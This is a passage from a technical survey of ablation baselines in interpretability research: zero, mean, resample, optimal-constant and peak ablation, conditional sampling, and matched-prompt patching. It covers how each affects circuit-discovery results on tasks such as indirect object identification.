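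The same pattern could also appear if trained constants made up for whatever a circuit lacked, since a mediocre circuit would then score close to the best one. On IOI, the random circuits' loss was 15 times that of the searched circuits under optimal ablation, 17 times under mean ablation and 22 times under counterfactual ablation. Trained constants therefore separate good circuits from random ones about as well as averages do. This is evidence against general leniency, but not against subtler tuning.

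A more specific worry is that the constants could lower the KL divergence just by adjusting the circuit's confidence. Suppose the intact model gives "John" a probability of 70 percent, and a circuit with averages in place of the removed components gives it 95 percent. If the remaining probability falls on other words in the same proportions, the KL divergence is 0.32. Constants that bring the circuit's confidence to 70 percent would reduce the divergence to zero, although the way the circuit picks out "John" hasn't changed.

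A searched circuit needs this correction less, because the search chose its edges to minimize the same divergence. Wang and colleagues developed their circuit mainly with the logit difference, which depends only on the logits of the two names. Training constants could therefore help the hand-found circuit more than the searched one and narrow the gap between them. Li and Janson could answer that the averages caused the excess confidence, which would make it a case of spoofing, and the comparison isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

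The hand-found circuits also probably aren't close to optimal. The study that found the Greater-Than circuit used counterfactual activations, so Li and Janson tested the circuit under its original baseline when they applied counterfactual ablation. Their search still found a smaller circuit with at least 70 percent lower loss. Spoofing might explain some of that difference, but so might edges that the original researchers missed or included unnecessarily. Comparing the edges would give more direct evidence. If the baselines differ mainly in spoofing, a search with trained constants should recover more of the hand-found edges than a search with averages.

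### Constants computed before the search

Training constants during a search becomes expensive as models grow. Mueller and colleagues tried a cheaper version in their benchmark, which compares search methods across several models and tasks. It departs from the original at nearly every stage:

| | Li and Janson | Mueller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When the constants are trained | During the search, and again for the final circuit | Once, before the search, for each component separately |
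| What training minimizes | Mismatch with the intact model's predictions | Error on the task's text (cross-entropy) |
| How the search uses them | Runs the model with the constants in place | Estimates each edge's effect from a slope |
| What fills the rest of the model in the final test | Trained constants | Activations from matched prompts |

The slope method, edge attribution patching, estimates how the score would change if an edge carried a different value. It multiplies the change in the activation by the slope of the score, measured at the activation from a normal run. This is much faster than ablating every edge, but it assumes that the score changes linearly with the activation.

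That assumption fits optimal constants poorly. Suppose again that a component outputs 4 or 6, and the next step computes (a − 5)². If the component outputs 4 and the trained constant is 6, the result is 1 either way, so the true effect is zero. But the slope at 4 is −2 and the activation changes by 2, so the estimated effect is −4. For the mean, 5, the estimate is −2 and the true effect is −1. The harmless constant therefore appears twice as damaging as the mean. An optimal constant may lie far from the real activation because the model responds to it nonlinearly, and a straight-line estimate does not capture that response.

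The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them. For each, it measures how much of the logit difference the circuit recovers, on a scale where the fully ablated model scores 0 and the intact model scores 1. The *distance* score is the average gap between the circuit's score and 1 over the range of sizes, so lower is better.

Mueller and colleagues tested the trained constants on GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion parameters, and a small transformer they had trained to do IOI with a known circuit. On the small transformer, the score is the AUC for ranking the circuit's true edges above the others.

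| Replacement used in the search | GPT-2, IOI (distance) | Qwen, IOI (distance) | Qwen, multiple choice (distance) | Known circuit (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched prompt | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal constant | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| None (random ranking) | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Searches with matched prompts gave the best distance scores here. They also beat searches with means in all 11 combinations of model and task, including those with Gemma and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues say this is expected because the final test also used matched prompts. Results on the known circuit support their explanation. Its answer key doesn't depend on an ablation test, and matched prompts came last of the three there, although the differences are small and come from a single model.

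Optimal constants did about as well as means on IOI and better on the multiple-choice questions. Results were more mixed on a second measure, the *performance* score, which is the average share of the logit difference recovered (higher is better). The benchmark builds separate circuits for this score, favoring components with a positive effect. On GPT-2, optimal constants scored 0.95 and means 0.29, hardly better than the 0.25 for a random ranking. On the multiple-choice questions, both scored 0.29. On IOI in Qwen, optimal constants scored 0.70 and means 0.71, but on the benchmark's private test set, which uses different names and objects, optimal constants scored 0.75 and means only 0.34. Optimal constants were thus sometimes much better than means and never much worse, but it is hard to conclude more from three combinations of model and task.

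These results don't contradict Li and Janson's, because the benchmark never tests a circuit with trained constants in place. The two studies also concern different sizes of circuit. Half of the benchmark's range is circuits with more than half of the model's edges. *Matryoshka attribution* points out that a random ranking collects about 0.25 on the performance score from this half alone, as the recovered share rises from about 0 to 1 (the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.5 × 1). Circuits with up to 5 percent of the edges make up only a twentieth of the range. Li and Janson found the largest advantage for trained constants within that twentieth, which includes their 1,000-edge circuits.

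### Training a search for one baseline

*Matryoshka attribution* shows how well a search can score when it trains with the same replacement that the benchmark uses. The method learns a single ranking of components meant to work for circuits of every size. At each step it picks a circuit size at random, blends the activations of the lower-ranked components with those from a matched prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. On the benchmark's private test set, its average performance score was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next best entry.

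At 5.6, the circuits' preference for the right answer is several times stronger than the model's. Components that normally work against the right answer can explain some of this, and the baseline enlarges their effect.

Suppose a head lowers the logit of whichever answer the prompt supports, and so contributes −1 to the logit difference. Replacing its output with an average over both kinds of prompt changes this contribution to 0, which raises the logit difference by 1. On a matched prompt with the opposite answer, the head lowers the logit of that answer instead, so inserting its output from that prompt changes the contribution to +1 and raises the logit difference by 2. If a search aims for the highest score, leaving the head out therefore improves the score twice as much with opposite-answer prompts as with the average.

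Such scores can hide poor results at small sizes, so the method's developers added a measure called compactness. It measures how often the circuit still prefers the right answer, with sizes spaced on a logarithmic scale so that small circuits carry more weight. On compactness, their method no longer consistently beat integrated gradients, an older technique that averages slopes along a path between the two prompts. It did better for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. When they changed the training to pick small circuits more often, their method beat integrated gradients on compactness, but its performance score became somewhat worse.

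## What other replacements have been proposed?

Most newer proposals are meant to fix one particular fault in the older baselines. Some come from work on steering or editing models, and no one has yet tested those as ablation methods.

### A neuron's most common value

A mean can fall between two clusters of activations, at a value the component never produces. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, insert the most common value instead and call this peak ablation. They sort a neuron's activations over a dataset into narrow bins and use the midpoint of the fullest bin. If a neuron outputs 4 on 60 percent of inputs and 6 on the rest, peak ablation inserts 4, while mean ablation inserts 4.8.

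The method is based on the hypothesis that each neuron has a resting value, usually near zero, and departs from it only when it detects something. If so, ablating the neuron both removes information and adds noise, which grows with the distance between the inserted value and the resting value.

The neurons in their tests were the individual numbers that attention heads produce before the output matrix. They ablated random selections of these neurons in two models that generate text (OPT and Mistral), one that fills in masked words (RoBERTa) and one that classifies images (ViT). With half the neurons ablated, the percentages of correct top predictions were:

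| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Peak | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampling (range of variants) | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

Peaks did best in the three text models, but beat means by only about 1.5 to 2 points. In OPT and RoBERTa, results vary by roughly that much between different random selections of neurons. With 90 percent of the neurons ablated, RoBERTa did better with zeros (11.2 percent) than with peaks (6.4 percent). Most of these neurons have activations distributed symmetrically around zero, which makes the three constants nearly equal, so large differences would have been surprising.

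Resampling did much worse, but the replacement activations came from unusual inputs: random characters, random tokens or text generated by OPT, and random pixels for ViT. Resampling usually takes activations from other natural inputs, so these figures may exaggerate the damage it does.

Peak ablation sets each neuron to its own most common value, but these values may never occur together. For example, if exactly one of three neurons outputs 1 on each input, the other two output 0, and each neuron outputs 1 equally often, then every neuron's most common value is 0. Ablating all three gives (0, 0, 0), which no input produces.

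Inserting a real value can also make the model confidently wrong. Suppose the two-input classifier from earlier, which is 99 percent sure of its answers, receives x on 60 percent of inputs and x′ on the rest. Peak ablation always inserts the activation for x, so the model is confidently wrong on 40 percent of inputs. Its average loss is 1.80, compared with 0.64 for a 50-50 guess. The optimal constant can't do worse than the peak on the task and loss that define it, but peak ablation needs no training, only a count of past activations.

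### Drawing a value that fits the rest

Resample ablation can insert an activation that is inconsistent with the rest of the network. Conditional sampling tries to prevent this by drawing the replacement from the values the component takes when the rest of the network is in its current state.

The conditional draw comes from research on input features, such as the pixels of an image. Blacking out one pixel, or copying it from another picture, can create an image unlike any in the training data. A conditional draw instead replaces the pixel with a value sampled from its distribution given the other pixels. That distribution is usually too hard to compute exactly, so researchers approximate it. Li and Janson cite Zintgraf and colleagues (2017), who conditioned on a small patch around the pixel instead of the whole image, and Chang and colleagues (2019), who used a generative model to fill in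 the missing part.

Inside a network, however, the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, as Li and Janson note, so a conditional draw gives back almost the same value. If the other activations predict a share R² of the component's variance V, the average squared displacement is

2V(1 − R²)

This is ordinary resample ablation when R² is 0, but when R² is 0.99 the ablation is a hundredth as large and barely changes the network.

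Suppose again that components a and b always output the same number, either 4 or 6. When b is 6, a conditional draw for a can only be 6. This avoids the conflict that mean or resample ablation would create, but it also leaves a's information in place. The ablation loss gap is therefore zero even if every later layer reads only a. Conditional sampling measures what a component adds to the information available elsewhere. It is a partial ablation because the replacement depends on the current input through the other activations.

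Researchers can condition the replacement on fewer features of the input, as counterfactual ablation does with matched prompts. They must then choose which features to hold fixed, and many tasks have no obvious matched prompt.

### Learned models of normal activations

A generative model that has learned which activations are normal could automate that decision. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models, the kind of network used in many image generators, on one billion residual stream activations from a middle layer of a Llama model. To correct an edited activation, they rescale it, mix it with an equal proportion of random noise, and use the diffusion model to remove the noise in 20 steps. The result should keep the main effect of the edit but look like an activation the language model could have produced.

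Passing ordinary activations from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through this process raised the language model's loss by 0.051, compared with 0.198 when a sparse autoencoder rebuilt the activations. In steering experiments, which add a direction to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour, the correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of effect. The longest training run took 5.6 days on one GPU.

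Luo and colleagues tested steering, not ablation. After an ablation, the diffusion model might restore the removed information, because it fills in missing details from whatever remains. It also handles one token position at a time and can't detect a conflict with activations at other positions.

*MANCE* (2026) applies a similar constraint when erasing a concept from an activation, allowing changes only along directions in which nearby natural activations vary. The hypothesis is that these edits disturb other concepts less than unrestricted edits that remove the target concept equally well.

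### Penalties for leaving the normal range

Instead of correcting an intervention afterwards, Grant and colleagues train it to stay close to natural activations. They work with distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap between inputs. Their method, the counterfactual latent loss, gives each swap a target: the average of natural activations that have the properties the swapped activation is supposed to have. If a swap should produce "large and red", the target is the average activation over inputs that really are large and red. Write ĥ for the swapped activation and h* for the target. The penalty is

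½ ‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ × cosine similarity of ĥ and h*

In a 7-billion-parameter language model, adding a small multiple of this penalty to the usual training loss reduced the distance from natural activations without lowering the swaps' accuracy.

They also tried a version of the penalty that applies only to the parts of the activation that carry the relevant properties. In a small artificial classifier with ten classes, the earth mover's distance along those parts was 0.032 when they trained for behaviour alone and 0.007 when they trained with the penalty alone, with accuracies of 99.7 and 99.9 percent respectively. The penalty also helped when they trained on one group of classes and tested on another. Over 30 training runs, distance explained 73 percent of the variation in accuracy on the new classes, though a difference of 0.1 in distance corresponded to a difference of only about 3.4 percentage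 points in accuracy.

The method requires labels for the properties. Its targets are averages, so they can fall between clusters. Grant and colleagues also point out that it shrinks harmless and harmful displacements alike, and that hidden pathways may still be active even when the displacement is smaller.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested that last point by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stay inactive on every ordinary test prompt but can respond to an intervention. Switching them off shows which interventions depended on them.

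Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention was a poor warning sign of false successes, which are interventions that worked through a planted pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures tended to place false successes closer to natural activations than genuine ones. The probability that a measure placed a false success farther away than a genuine one was between 0.21 and 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can be enough to alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often needs a larger one.

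They therefore penalized unusual activations in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, distributed alignment search had relied mainly on planted pathways in 98.5 to 100 percent of its successes for three of the four kinds of pathway. The penalty reduced that share to between 4.5 and 4.7 percent and lowered the success rate from 94–98 to 87–89 percent. The penalty worked much less well when they barred the search from the directions the model actually uses. The search then succeeded less often, but at least 92 percent of its remaining successes still relied on planted pathways.

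A related check limits every later neuron to the range it naturally has when the model gives the same answer, then measures how much of the decision disappears. In unmodified models, at most 0.8 percent of successes with standard interventions depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. This result is only partly reassuring, because the check missed at least 97 percent of the false successes from planted pathways whose neurons each stayed within range.

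All these penalties apply to swaps that researchers train. Researchers could in principle add a similar penalty when training an optimal constant, since nothing else in the training is designed to keep the constant near real activations.

### Training the network to manage without the part

Zeros are a fairer replacement in a network trained with dropout, but dropout also spreads the network's computation over more components. Li and Janson add that training with dropout directly favors small zero-ablation gaps, so a small gap may reflect the training method more than what the component normally does.

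Training a smaller network from scratch removes the need for a replacement. *Beyond receptive fields* compared this with ablation in convolutional networks that label every position in a sequence. Each network contains blocks that let a position use information from further away. Deleting a block from a trained network is the same as zero ablation, as it is with attention heads.

On simulated genomes, deleting these blocks lowered accuracy by 35.1 percentage points, while a network trained without them was 4.2 points less accurate, a ratio of 8.3. On real human genomes, the losses were 29.2 and 1.8 points, a ratio of 16.1.

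The reason lies in the normalization layers, which rescale activations by their mean and spread. When a layer computes these statistics along the whole sequence, every position receives a summary of the entire input. Each deleted block takes its own normalization layers with it and so cuts part of this route. A network trained without the blocks learns to get the summary from the normalization layers it still has. Changing only the normalization, at one level of difficulty, gave these losses in percentage points:

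| Normalization statistics | Loss by ablation | Loss by retraining | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Separate for each position | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Fixed after training | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Along the sequence | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Along the sequence and across channels | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The ablation losses hardly differ between the rows, so ablation alone would not have revealed the second route. The tenfold gap is specific to this design and to tasks where the same label continues for long stretches. Transformers usually normalize each token separately, which removes this route. Retraining a large language model also takes far more compute than ablation, and it must be repeated for every component studied.

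### Several constants instead of one

A single constant can't stand in for a component that works like a switch, which is why Li and Janson suggest training several. With k constants, the optimal gap becomes:

smallest possible average over X of [ minimum over j of the loss with a<sub>j</sub> inserted ]

The inner minimum is taken over the k constants separately for each prompt, and the outer minimum is taken over the values of a₁ to a<sub>k</sub>. For the earlier component that outputs −1 or +1, using both values as constants reduces the gap from 2.25 to zero. Li and Janson intend this as a test of whether a component sorts inputs into a few classes and passes on only the class.

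The proposal comes without an experiment, and a low loss would need careful interpretation. The procedure picks the constant after seeing which gives the best result, so the choice itself can give the model the correct answer. For example, on an IOI dataset with 100 names, 100 constants that each promote one name could give a low loss at any component able to promote names, even one that normally does something else. A fair test would have to predict the constant from the component's real activation.

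Another of their extensions tests where a component stores its information. It keeps the part of the activation in a chosen subspace and replaces the rest with a trained constant. If the loss barely changes, the model doesn't need the variation outside that subspace.

### Requiring many replacements to work

Optimal ablation looks for one replacement that does little damage. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, instead require the output to be preserved when the parts that are unnecessary on an input are removed completely, partly or not at all, in any combination.

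Bushnaq and colleagues write each of the model's weight matrices as a sum of simple matrices, trained so that as few as possible are needed on any input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), an earlier version of the approach, shrinks the unneeded matrices by random amounts. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the amounts that do the most damage.

Shrinking pieces by random amounts can make them look unnecessary when many small effects cancel. Suppose 50 pieces each add 0.1 to an output and another 50 each subtract 0.1. Removing all 100 changes nothing, and shrinking each by a random amount typically changes the output by only about 0.3. Removing just the 50 positive pieces changes it by 5, so the pieces do matter, and a search for the worst case would find this.

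Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about half the size of GPT-2 small. The method requires first learning a decomposition of the whole model, whereas ordinary ablation can start from any existing head or neuron. It also shares a weakness of zero ablation, in that a piece that only adds an essential constant offset would count as necessary on every input.

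## Is there a correct baseline, or does each answer a different question?

Miller and colleagues hold that these baselines measure different things, rather than that most of them are wrong. They argue that a set of prompts doesn't define a task, because the ablation determines how much of the computation a circuit has to do. In their compiled model, with the same prompts, the edge that carries positions belongs in the correct circuit if the task includes working out positions, but not if the positions are given.

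For the indirect object identification (IOI) task, they recommend zero ablation if the researcher wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name comes next, and mean ablation if the researcher wants only the part that picks the right name once the model is going to output one.

Miller and colleagues argue that a researcher's claim about a circuit determines some of the ablation settings. A researcher who describes a circuit as a set of edges should ablate edges, and one who specifies token positions should test the circuit at those positions. But they think the claim often doesn't determine which value to insert.

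Their advice on IOI combines two decisions that researchers can make separately. Zeros remove both the information that a name comes next and constant offsets that have nothing to do with names. An average over general text separates the two:

| Value in place of the removed components | General offsets | "A name comes next" | Which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Removed | Removed | Removed |
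| Mean over general text | Kept | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Mean over ABC prompts | Kept | Kept | Removed |

The general-text mean is a better baseline than zeros for studying how the model comes to output a name, because zero ablation also requires the circuit to supply the offsets.

### Does a clear question have only one answer?

A stricter position is that a clear question always has one correct ablation, so if two baselines both seem reasonable, the researcher hasn't yet said what the experiment is for. On this view, a researcher asking what it would take to produce a behaviour from nothing would use zeros, while one asking how the model typically behaves when a component carries no information about the prompt would average over the activations the component might have had.

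This is compatible with Miller and colleagues' view, since on both accounts the baseline follows from the question. But the stricter position raises a doubt about mean ablation, which may answer no question of its own and serve only as a cheap approximation to resampling. Three quantities are involved:

- M(x, E[A(X′)]), the output when the component holds its average activation (mean ablation)
- M(x, A(X′)), the output for one activation drawn at random (a single resample)
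- E[M(x, A(X′))], the average output over all such draws

The typical behaviour that the question asks about is the model's average output over the component's possible activations. Mean ablation and a single resample each estimate this average with one run of the model. If the output is linear in the activation, mean ablation gives the average exactly, while a single resample gives a noisy estimate. If the output isn't linear, mean ablation can be wrong however much data goes into the mean. For example, if a component outputs 4 or 6 equally often and feeds a step that computes (a − 5)², the average output is 1, but mean ablation gives 0.

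One argument for mean ablation is that a resampled activation, such as one taken from a "Tom" prompt, pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer.

The measured loss depends on whether the researcher averages the losses or the predictions. The ablation loss gap is the average of the losses from separate draws. For the two-input classifier that is 99 percent sure of its answers, this gives a loss of 2.25. If the researcher averages the predictions first, the right and wrong draws combine into a 50/50 prediction, and the loss is 0.64. Averaging the predictions first never gives a higher KL divergence than averaging the losses.

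Averaging the predictions over many draws can even give a lower loss than the optimal constant. When the next step reads only the sign of the component's output, every constant leaves this classifier with a loss of at least 2.25, but the averaged prediction still has a loss of 0.64. This doesn't contradict Li and Janson's proof, which concerns the average of the losses. However, each prompt needs many runs, and the averaged prediction isn't the output of any one run. Averaging also can't repair a draw that conflicts with the rest of the network and produces nonsense.

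Mean ablation exactly answers the question of how well a model will work after some of its components are permanently replaced by their average outputs. García-Carrasco and colleagues wanted a smaller model, so they deleted components and kept each one's average output as a constant term. The finished model will use these constants, so the researcher should test it with them rather than with resampled outputs.

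### The case for resampling

In causal scrubbing, Redwood Research derives the replacement from the hypothesis being tested. The hypothesis specifies what certain components represent and treats the rest as unimportant. For a network that receives three numbers, the hypothesis might be that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B does the same for the second, D outputs whether either check succeeded, and C doesn't affect the behaviour.

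If that is right, a researcher can make two kinds of replacement without harming the network's performance:

1. On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can give A its activation from (8, 0, 4), because the first number is greater than 3 in both.
2. The researcher can give C its activation from any input at all.

The algorithm works backwards from the output and makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows. If the loss rises much, the hypothesis is missing something. Resampling an unimportant component is the second kind of replacement. The hypothesis doesn't justify substituting zeros or means, because a claim about what information a component carries doesn't imply that the network can handle a value it has never received.

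Redwood Research objects that zero and mean ablation take the model off its usual distribution in an unprincipled way, can affect measured performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the model may depend on. Earlier sections covered the first objection, but the other two need examples.

Mean ablation can have unpredictable effects. Suppose a model judges statements true or false, and one component's normal activations don't affect the verdict. The component never outputs its mean, so training never determined how later layers should respond to that value. If they happen to lean towards "true", mean ablation would raise accuracy on a dataset of mostly true statements and lower it on one of mostly false statements. The component would look harmful in the first experiment and useful in the second, while resampling would show no effect in either.

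Mean ablation removes a component's variation across prompts, which can make a circuit look more reliable than the model it is supposed to explain. Suppose a circuit always contributes 1 to the logit difference in favour of the right answer. An unrelated component contributes 2 on a quarter of prompts, 0 on half and −2 on the remaining quarter, regardless of which answer is right. The intact model's logit difference is then 3, 1 or −1, and it is right three quarters of the time. If the unrelated component is replaced with its mean, 0, the logit difference is always 1 and the answer is always right. Resampling the component instead gives the right answer three quarters of the time, as in the intact model, though not necessarily on the same prompts.

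Li and Janson object that resampling adds damage through spoofing, where the substituted activation misleads the model. This matters more when measuring a component's importance than when testing whether it has any. A loss measured by KL divergence can't be negative, so if it averages zero over all draws, essentially every activation the component produces must be harmless on every prompt. The best constant must then be harmless too. The reverse doesn't hold, since one constant can be harmless while other activations mislead the model.

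A component that passes under resampling therefore meets a stricter standard than one that passes under optimal ablation.

### The defence of the mean

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers use means even though they know these objections. They trained small transformers on Python code with most of the weights held at zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could choose reliably between two completions while every other node stayed at its mean over the training data. A node is very small, such as a single neuron. The circuit that closes a string with the right kind of quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

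They concede that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing, and describe mean ablation as a strictly weaker test than resampling from the training data. It is usually weaker in practice, but not strictly weaker, because the component that outputs 4 or 6 passes the resampling test and fails the mean test.

In reply to the off-distribution objection, they argue that unusual values matter only if the circuit depends on nodes outside it, and that even then the values should do harm much more often than good. They similarly argue that unpredictable effects probably add noise and make circuits look worse on average, so these effects are unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. To address lost variation, they also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model intact, which severely damages performance.

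The first two replies would be convincing for a circuit chosen in advance. But a search compares many circuits and keeps the one with the best combination of size and loss, so it can favour a circuit that the unusual values happen to help. The researchers also rescale and shift each circuit's final logits after the search, because the circuits' confidence is often badly off. They say it is unclear whether this is principled in general.

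Ablating the circuit would reveal a spare mechanism that could do the task without it, but not a circuit that works only when the rest of the model is inactive, as in the example with the unrelated component. These circuits also have to give the right answer rather than reproduce the model's predictions, so a circuit more reliable than the model would count as a success.

Some of the researchers' best evidence doesn't depend on any baseline. One circuit determines whether to close a nested list by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. The researchers predicted that a longer list would dilute this average and lead the model to treat nested lists as flat. The unablated model did make more mistakes on longer lists. A prediction like this can support a circuit that mean ablation helped to find, even for someone who distrusts mean ablation.

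### The case for complete removal

Park and colleagues justify using zeros by saying they want to know what happens to a model's benchmark scores when a group of heads is turned off completely. They describe this as a test of sensitivity to removing heads, and say explicitly that they don't claim zero is the only correct value.

They also had a practical reason. Mean ablation needs a suitable reference distribution, ideally one that matches the prompts in structure and token position. This is easy to arrange for IOI prompts, which come from a few templates. Solutions to mathematics problems vary widely in length and content. The same token position may fall in the setup of one solution and the final check of another, so an average over activations at that position may not represent anything in particular.

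In a pilot test on the smaller of their two main models, Park and colleagues mean-ablated five heads linked to reasoning and, separately, five heads from the base model's circuit. Each ablation reduced the score on a mathematics contest from about 60 to about 50. They concluded that mean ablation hardly separated the two groups.

But the two groups of heads may really be about equally important on that contest. In the main experiment, which used zeros, the score fell from 66.2 to 59.0 without the reasoning heads and to 53.0 without the base-model heads. The groups did differ under zeros, but the base-model heads appeared more important. Park and colleagues take a large drop as evidence only that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely.

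Researchers can design a network so that zero has a special meaning. The weight-sparse transformers use a normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, chosen to give zero a privileged role in the residual stream, and only about a quarter of the activations at each node location are nonzero. Their designers still used mean ablation to test circuits.

### The case for matched prompts

An activation carries many pieces of information at once. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", these include the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a location. Ablating a component can harm the answer if the model needs any one of them. *How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends matched prompts because they let a researcher vary one piece of information and hold the others fixed:

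| Second prompt | What differs | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| "Il Colosseo è dentro" | Language | Where the model represents the language |
| "The Louvre is in" | Landmark | Where it identifies the landmark and recalls its location |

Changing "The Colosseum is in the city of" to "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates the components that determine which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

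Zhang and Nanda prefer matched prompts partly because of a comparison between word swaps and Gaussian noise in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time at the subject's last token. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise and a much weaker one with word swaps. When they varied the number of restored layers, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

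On IOI, noise seemed to disrupt the mechanism itself. One duplicate token head in GPT-2 small's first layer normally attends from the second occurrence of a name to the first, which helps the model find the answer. Noise largely destroyed this attention pattern, and the head then appeared to harm the model's performance, which it did not when the names were swapped instead. The name mover heads also kept their usual attention pattern under swapping, with the roles of the two names exchanged.

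Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, word swaps gave the sharper peak. Their comparison supports ordinary prompts over noisy ones, but it doesn't show that matched prompts are better than means or random resampling, because they didn't test those here.

Matched prompts make patching precise by controlling for what the prompts share, but this means patching can't find components that do the same thing on both. For example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds components that distinguish the two leaders, but not components that recognize a political leader or determine that the answer is a country.

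One real example is a circuit in the weight-sparse transformers that tracks whether a variable in a piece of code is a set or a string, so that the model can later continue with ".add" for a set or "+=" for a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines its type. When the name appears again, another head uses the copied name to find that place and retrieve the type.

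The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name and differ only in the type. Patching between them therefore replaces the name with itself, so the first step appears to do nothing. Patching in means over the training data instead removes the name, which shows that the step is necessary. In the researchers' early experiments, it was easier for circuits to score well with matched prompts, but those circuits were unsatisfying as explanations.

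*How to use and interpret activation patching* addresses this problem. It recommends narrow changes during exploration, to find out what each component tracks. For confirming a circuit, it recommends broad changes, so that everything the circuit is supposed to compute varies. In the variable task, a second set of pairs with different names would have revealed the missing step.

Li and Janson's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns tasks where nobody can construct good pairs. Zeros, means, resampling and optimal constants work on any collection of prompts, but matched prompts need a rule for removing the relevant information and keeping everything else. A person has to invent a new rule for each task, partly by judgement. For a broad behaviour such as predicting ordinary text, it isn't clear what the matched version of a prompt would be.

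This objection limits where researchers can use matched prompts, but it doesn't apply to tasks like IOI, where the pairs are easy to build and the researcher wants to know about one particular difference.

### How two sound experiments can disagree

Patching and ablation can give opposite answers even on a single pair of prompts, without either being wrong. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves this for an idealized network that decides by the sign of a score. The score is the sum of the components' contributions, and changing one contribution doesn't change the others.

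Take two inputs, P with a positive score and N with a negative one. Write c(P) and c(N) for one component's contributions on these inputs. Running the network on N, a researcher can change that contribution in two ways:

- Patching in the component's activation from P changes the score by c(P) − c(N).
- Deleting the component changes the score by −c(N).

The effect of patching depends on how much a component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deletion depends on how large that contribution is on the current input. Either quantity can be large when the other is small.

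In Khemais's example, with two components, each contributes 1 on P and −0.5 on N. The scores are 2 and −1. The table shows what happens on N when the researcher changes only the first component, with a row added for mean ablation when P and N are equally common:

| Intervention | First component | Second component | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | Negative |
| Patch from P | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Positive |
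| Zero | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | Negative |
| Mean | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Negative |

The two components are identical, so patching either one reverses the decision and deleting either one doesn't. A researcher who only patched would report two powerful components, while one who only deleted would report two dispensable ones, even though both measured the network correctly.

The opposite can happen too. Suppose a component contributes −2 on both inputs and everything else contributes 4 on P and 1 on N, so the scores are again 2 and −1. Patching the component changes nothing, because its contribution is the same on both inputs. Deleting it raises the score on N from −1 to 1 and reverses the decision. The component supplies a constant offset that the network needs but that doesn't distinguish the inputs.

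In this idealized network, every baseline measures a contrast, so choosing a baseline means choosing what to compare the present activation with. Inserting an activation that contributes c changes the score by c − c(N), and the level is the contrast with zero. In the first example, mean ablation changes the score by 0.75, half of the 1.5 from patching, because the mean lies halfway between the two contributions.

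Khemais's ablations edit the model's weights, but for a single component this gives the same result as changing its output during a run. In a small transformer trained on an artificial task, Khemais found that patching and ablation disagreed at one site. Patching in an activation from another input pushed the output past the one that other input normally produces, yet after ablation the model still answered most inputs of the kind that had received the patch correctly. In the theory, this happens without any component adjusting to the damage, though it could be mistaken for self-repair.

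Real networks aren't fully additive. Removing an attention head changes the input to the MLP block in the same layer, so the block's contribution changes too. Khemais derived a formula for this interaction and measured the interaction in 39 ablations of small trained transformers. The larger the interaction, the worse the additive theory predicted the ablated network's behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 ablations suggested a clear threshold below which the theory was reliable, but the next 25 didn't support it.

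### Matching the baseline to the question

Miller and colleagues ask researchers to describe their procedure precisely and to say which task they expect the circuit to perform. For any baseline, a reader needs to know which components and token positions the experiment changed, whether it ablated nodes or edges, and how it measured the damage. The last column below lists what else the reader needs to know for each baseline.

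| Research question | Baseline | What a positive result supports | What to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a smaller model do without this component? | Zeros, or a constant that the smaller model will keep | Little damage: the smaller model can do the tested tasks | Every task tested, and any retraining |
| What happens if these heads contribute nothing at all? | Zeros | Large damage: the model needs their average output, their variation or both | Damage from random groups of the same size, and from means where possible |
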